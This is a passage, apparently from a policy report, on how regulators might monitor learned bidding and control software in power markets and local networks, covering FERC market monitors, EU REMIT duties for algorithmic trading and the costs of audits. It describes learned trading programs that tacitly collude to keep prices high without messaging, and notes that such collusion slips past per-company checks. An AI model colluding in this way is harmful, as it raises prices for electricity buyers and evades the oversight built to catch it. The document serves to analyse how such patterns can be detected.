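FERC also requires the regional grid operators it regulates to have a market monitor. The monitor studies how well the wholesale market works, suggests better rules and reports suspicious conduct to FERC. It can investigate high prices even if every power station is working and nobody has broken a rule.

Monitors can calculate a benchmark because the market already collects every seller's offers. California's monitor, for example, has rerun auctions using estimates of power stations' costs in place of their offers, then compared the resulting prices with the real ones. In the earlier example, where a company with a cost of $30 offered its power at $119, this comparison would reveal a markup of $89 per megawatt-hour.

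In some US markets, the operator also tests for competition before the price is set. If there is too little, it replaces a seller's offer with one based on the seller's estimated cost. This works like runtime assurance for prices and applies equally to human traders and learned bidders.

The method has weaknesses. A battery's costs are hard to estimate, and tests based on ownership can miss the effects of shared bidding software, as Eschenbaum's study of Australia suggests. A regulator could partly fill that gap by requiring each seller to name its software supplier, but it would then have to look for joint effects, because a supplier's name doesn't show how the software behaves.

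### Europe's rules on algorithmic energy trading

A 2024 revision of REMIT, the EU's law against energy market abuse, added specific duties for algorithmic trading in wholesale energy. They apply when a computer decides details of an order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. Companies must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, and prevent faulty orders and disorderly trading. They must also notify their national regulator and the EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, that they use algorithmic trading. The national regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategy and its controls.

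These duties would help catch a program that floods the market with mistaken orders. They are less useful against two power stations whose trading programs have each learned to offer at $90 instead of $60. Both programs work correctly and trade in an orderly way, and each company can truthfully describe its strategy as maximising its own profit. Ofgem warns that AI that fixes prices or passes confidential information between competitors could break competition law, but these two programs can keep prices high without exchanging any messages.

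REMIT also requires companies to report their orders and trades to ACER. This gives the authorities data from both sides of the market, which they could search for the punishments that sustain tacit collusion. The reporting duty may therefore help them detect a joint pattern more than the duties written specifically for algorithms do.

### Who can check a shared network?

Market monitors work because one organisation has the offers, the rules and a way to rerun the auction. On a local power network, this information is usually divided among several companies.

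| | One company's controllers | Several companies on a local network | Wholesale electricity market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The company | The network operator has the total load; owners and suppliers have the device records | The market operator and its monitor |
| Who can compute a benchmark | The company, if it has a good network model | The network operator, if the others share device limits and costs | The monitor, using the market's rules and software |
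| Who pays for a poor pattern | The company or its customers | Often other users of the network | Electricity buyers |

Company-level checks are cheaper and make it clear who is responsible. They are enough when one company owns all the controllers and pays for any waste they cause. A water utility with two pumping stations can compute its own benchmark, and its regulator may only need to ask for the result.

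Ten companies on a shared network can each submit an accurate report without revealing a problem caused by their combined load, as with the chargers that all followed the same random signal. Somebody has to add up the load by time and place. The network operator is usually best placed to do this, but it may not know what each charger is meant to achieve or what a change would cost its owner.

If the network operator earns a return on new cables, it has less reason to find a software change that would make them unnecessary. An independent body could repeat the calculation, or the regulator could let the operator keep part of the savings it finds.

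Someone also has to pay for the checks. Market monitors usually recover their costs from companies in the market, which can pass those costs on to customers. The same arrangement could work for a local network, but it is hard to justify where the possible saving is small.

### The case against new duties

Suppose the loss audit of twelve controllers costs $150,000. It found a change worth $18,000 a month, so it would pay for itself in just over eight months. On a network a tenth of that size, the same percentage saving would be worth $1,800 a month, and a $150,000 audit would take almost seven years to pay for itself. The supplier would probably have changed the software long before then, so requiring the audit of every utility would waste money at the smallest ones.

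Delay can cost even more. The learned controllers in that example save $30,000 a month compared with the old rules. If a regulator held them back for a year while the utility completed the audit, customers would lose $360,000 in savings. Closing the entire remaining gap would save another $24,000 a month, so it would take fifteen months to make up for the delay. Frontier Economics similarly counts the benefits that a control prevents as part of its cost.

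This is a good reason to look for wasted energy after the controllers start work, but a much weaker reason to postpone checks on margin, because a single blackout can cost more than years of savings. A regulator could require outage simulations before approval and leave the search for cheaper patterns until the first year of operation.

Confidentiality is another serious objection. Bids reveal a company's strategy, and sharing them with competitors could make collusion easier. CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan more precise damage. A regulator can reduce these risks by testing sealed copies of the software and publishing only totals, but a central store of detailed network data will still attract attackers.

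There is little direct evidence of the problem. Frontier argues that Ofgem shouldn't create a new assurance regime before the evidence warrants one, and Oxera wants new rules to cover only risks that existing ones miss. Both positions are reasonable, but if the evidence exists only in the combined records of several companies, a regulator that waits for one of them to report it may wait indefinitely.

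A regulator could study one network, using volunteers and a fixed budget, before imposing any general duty to test. It might still require companies to keep logs from the start, provided the storage is cheap and secure, because a later study cannot recover measurements that a company never saved.
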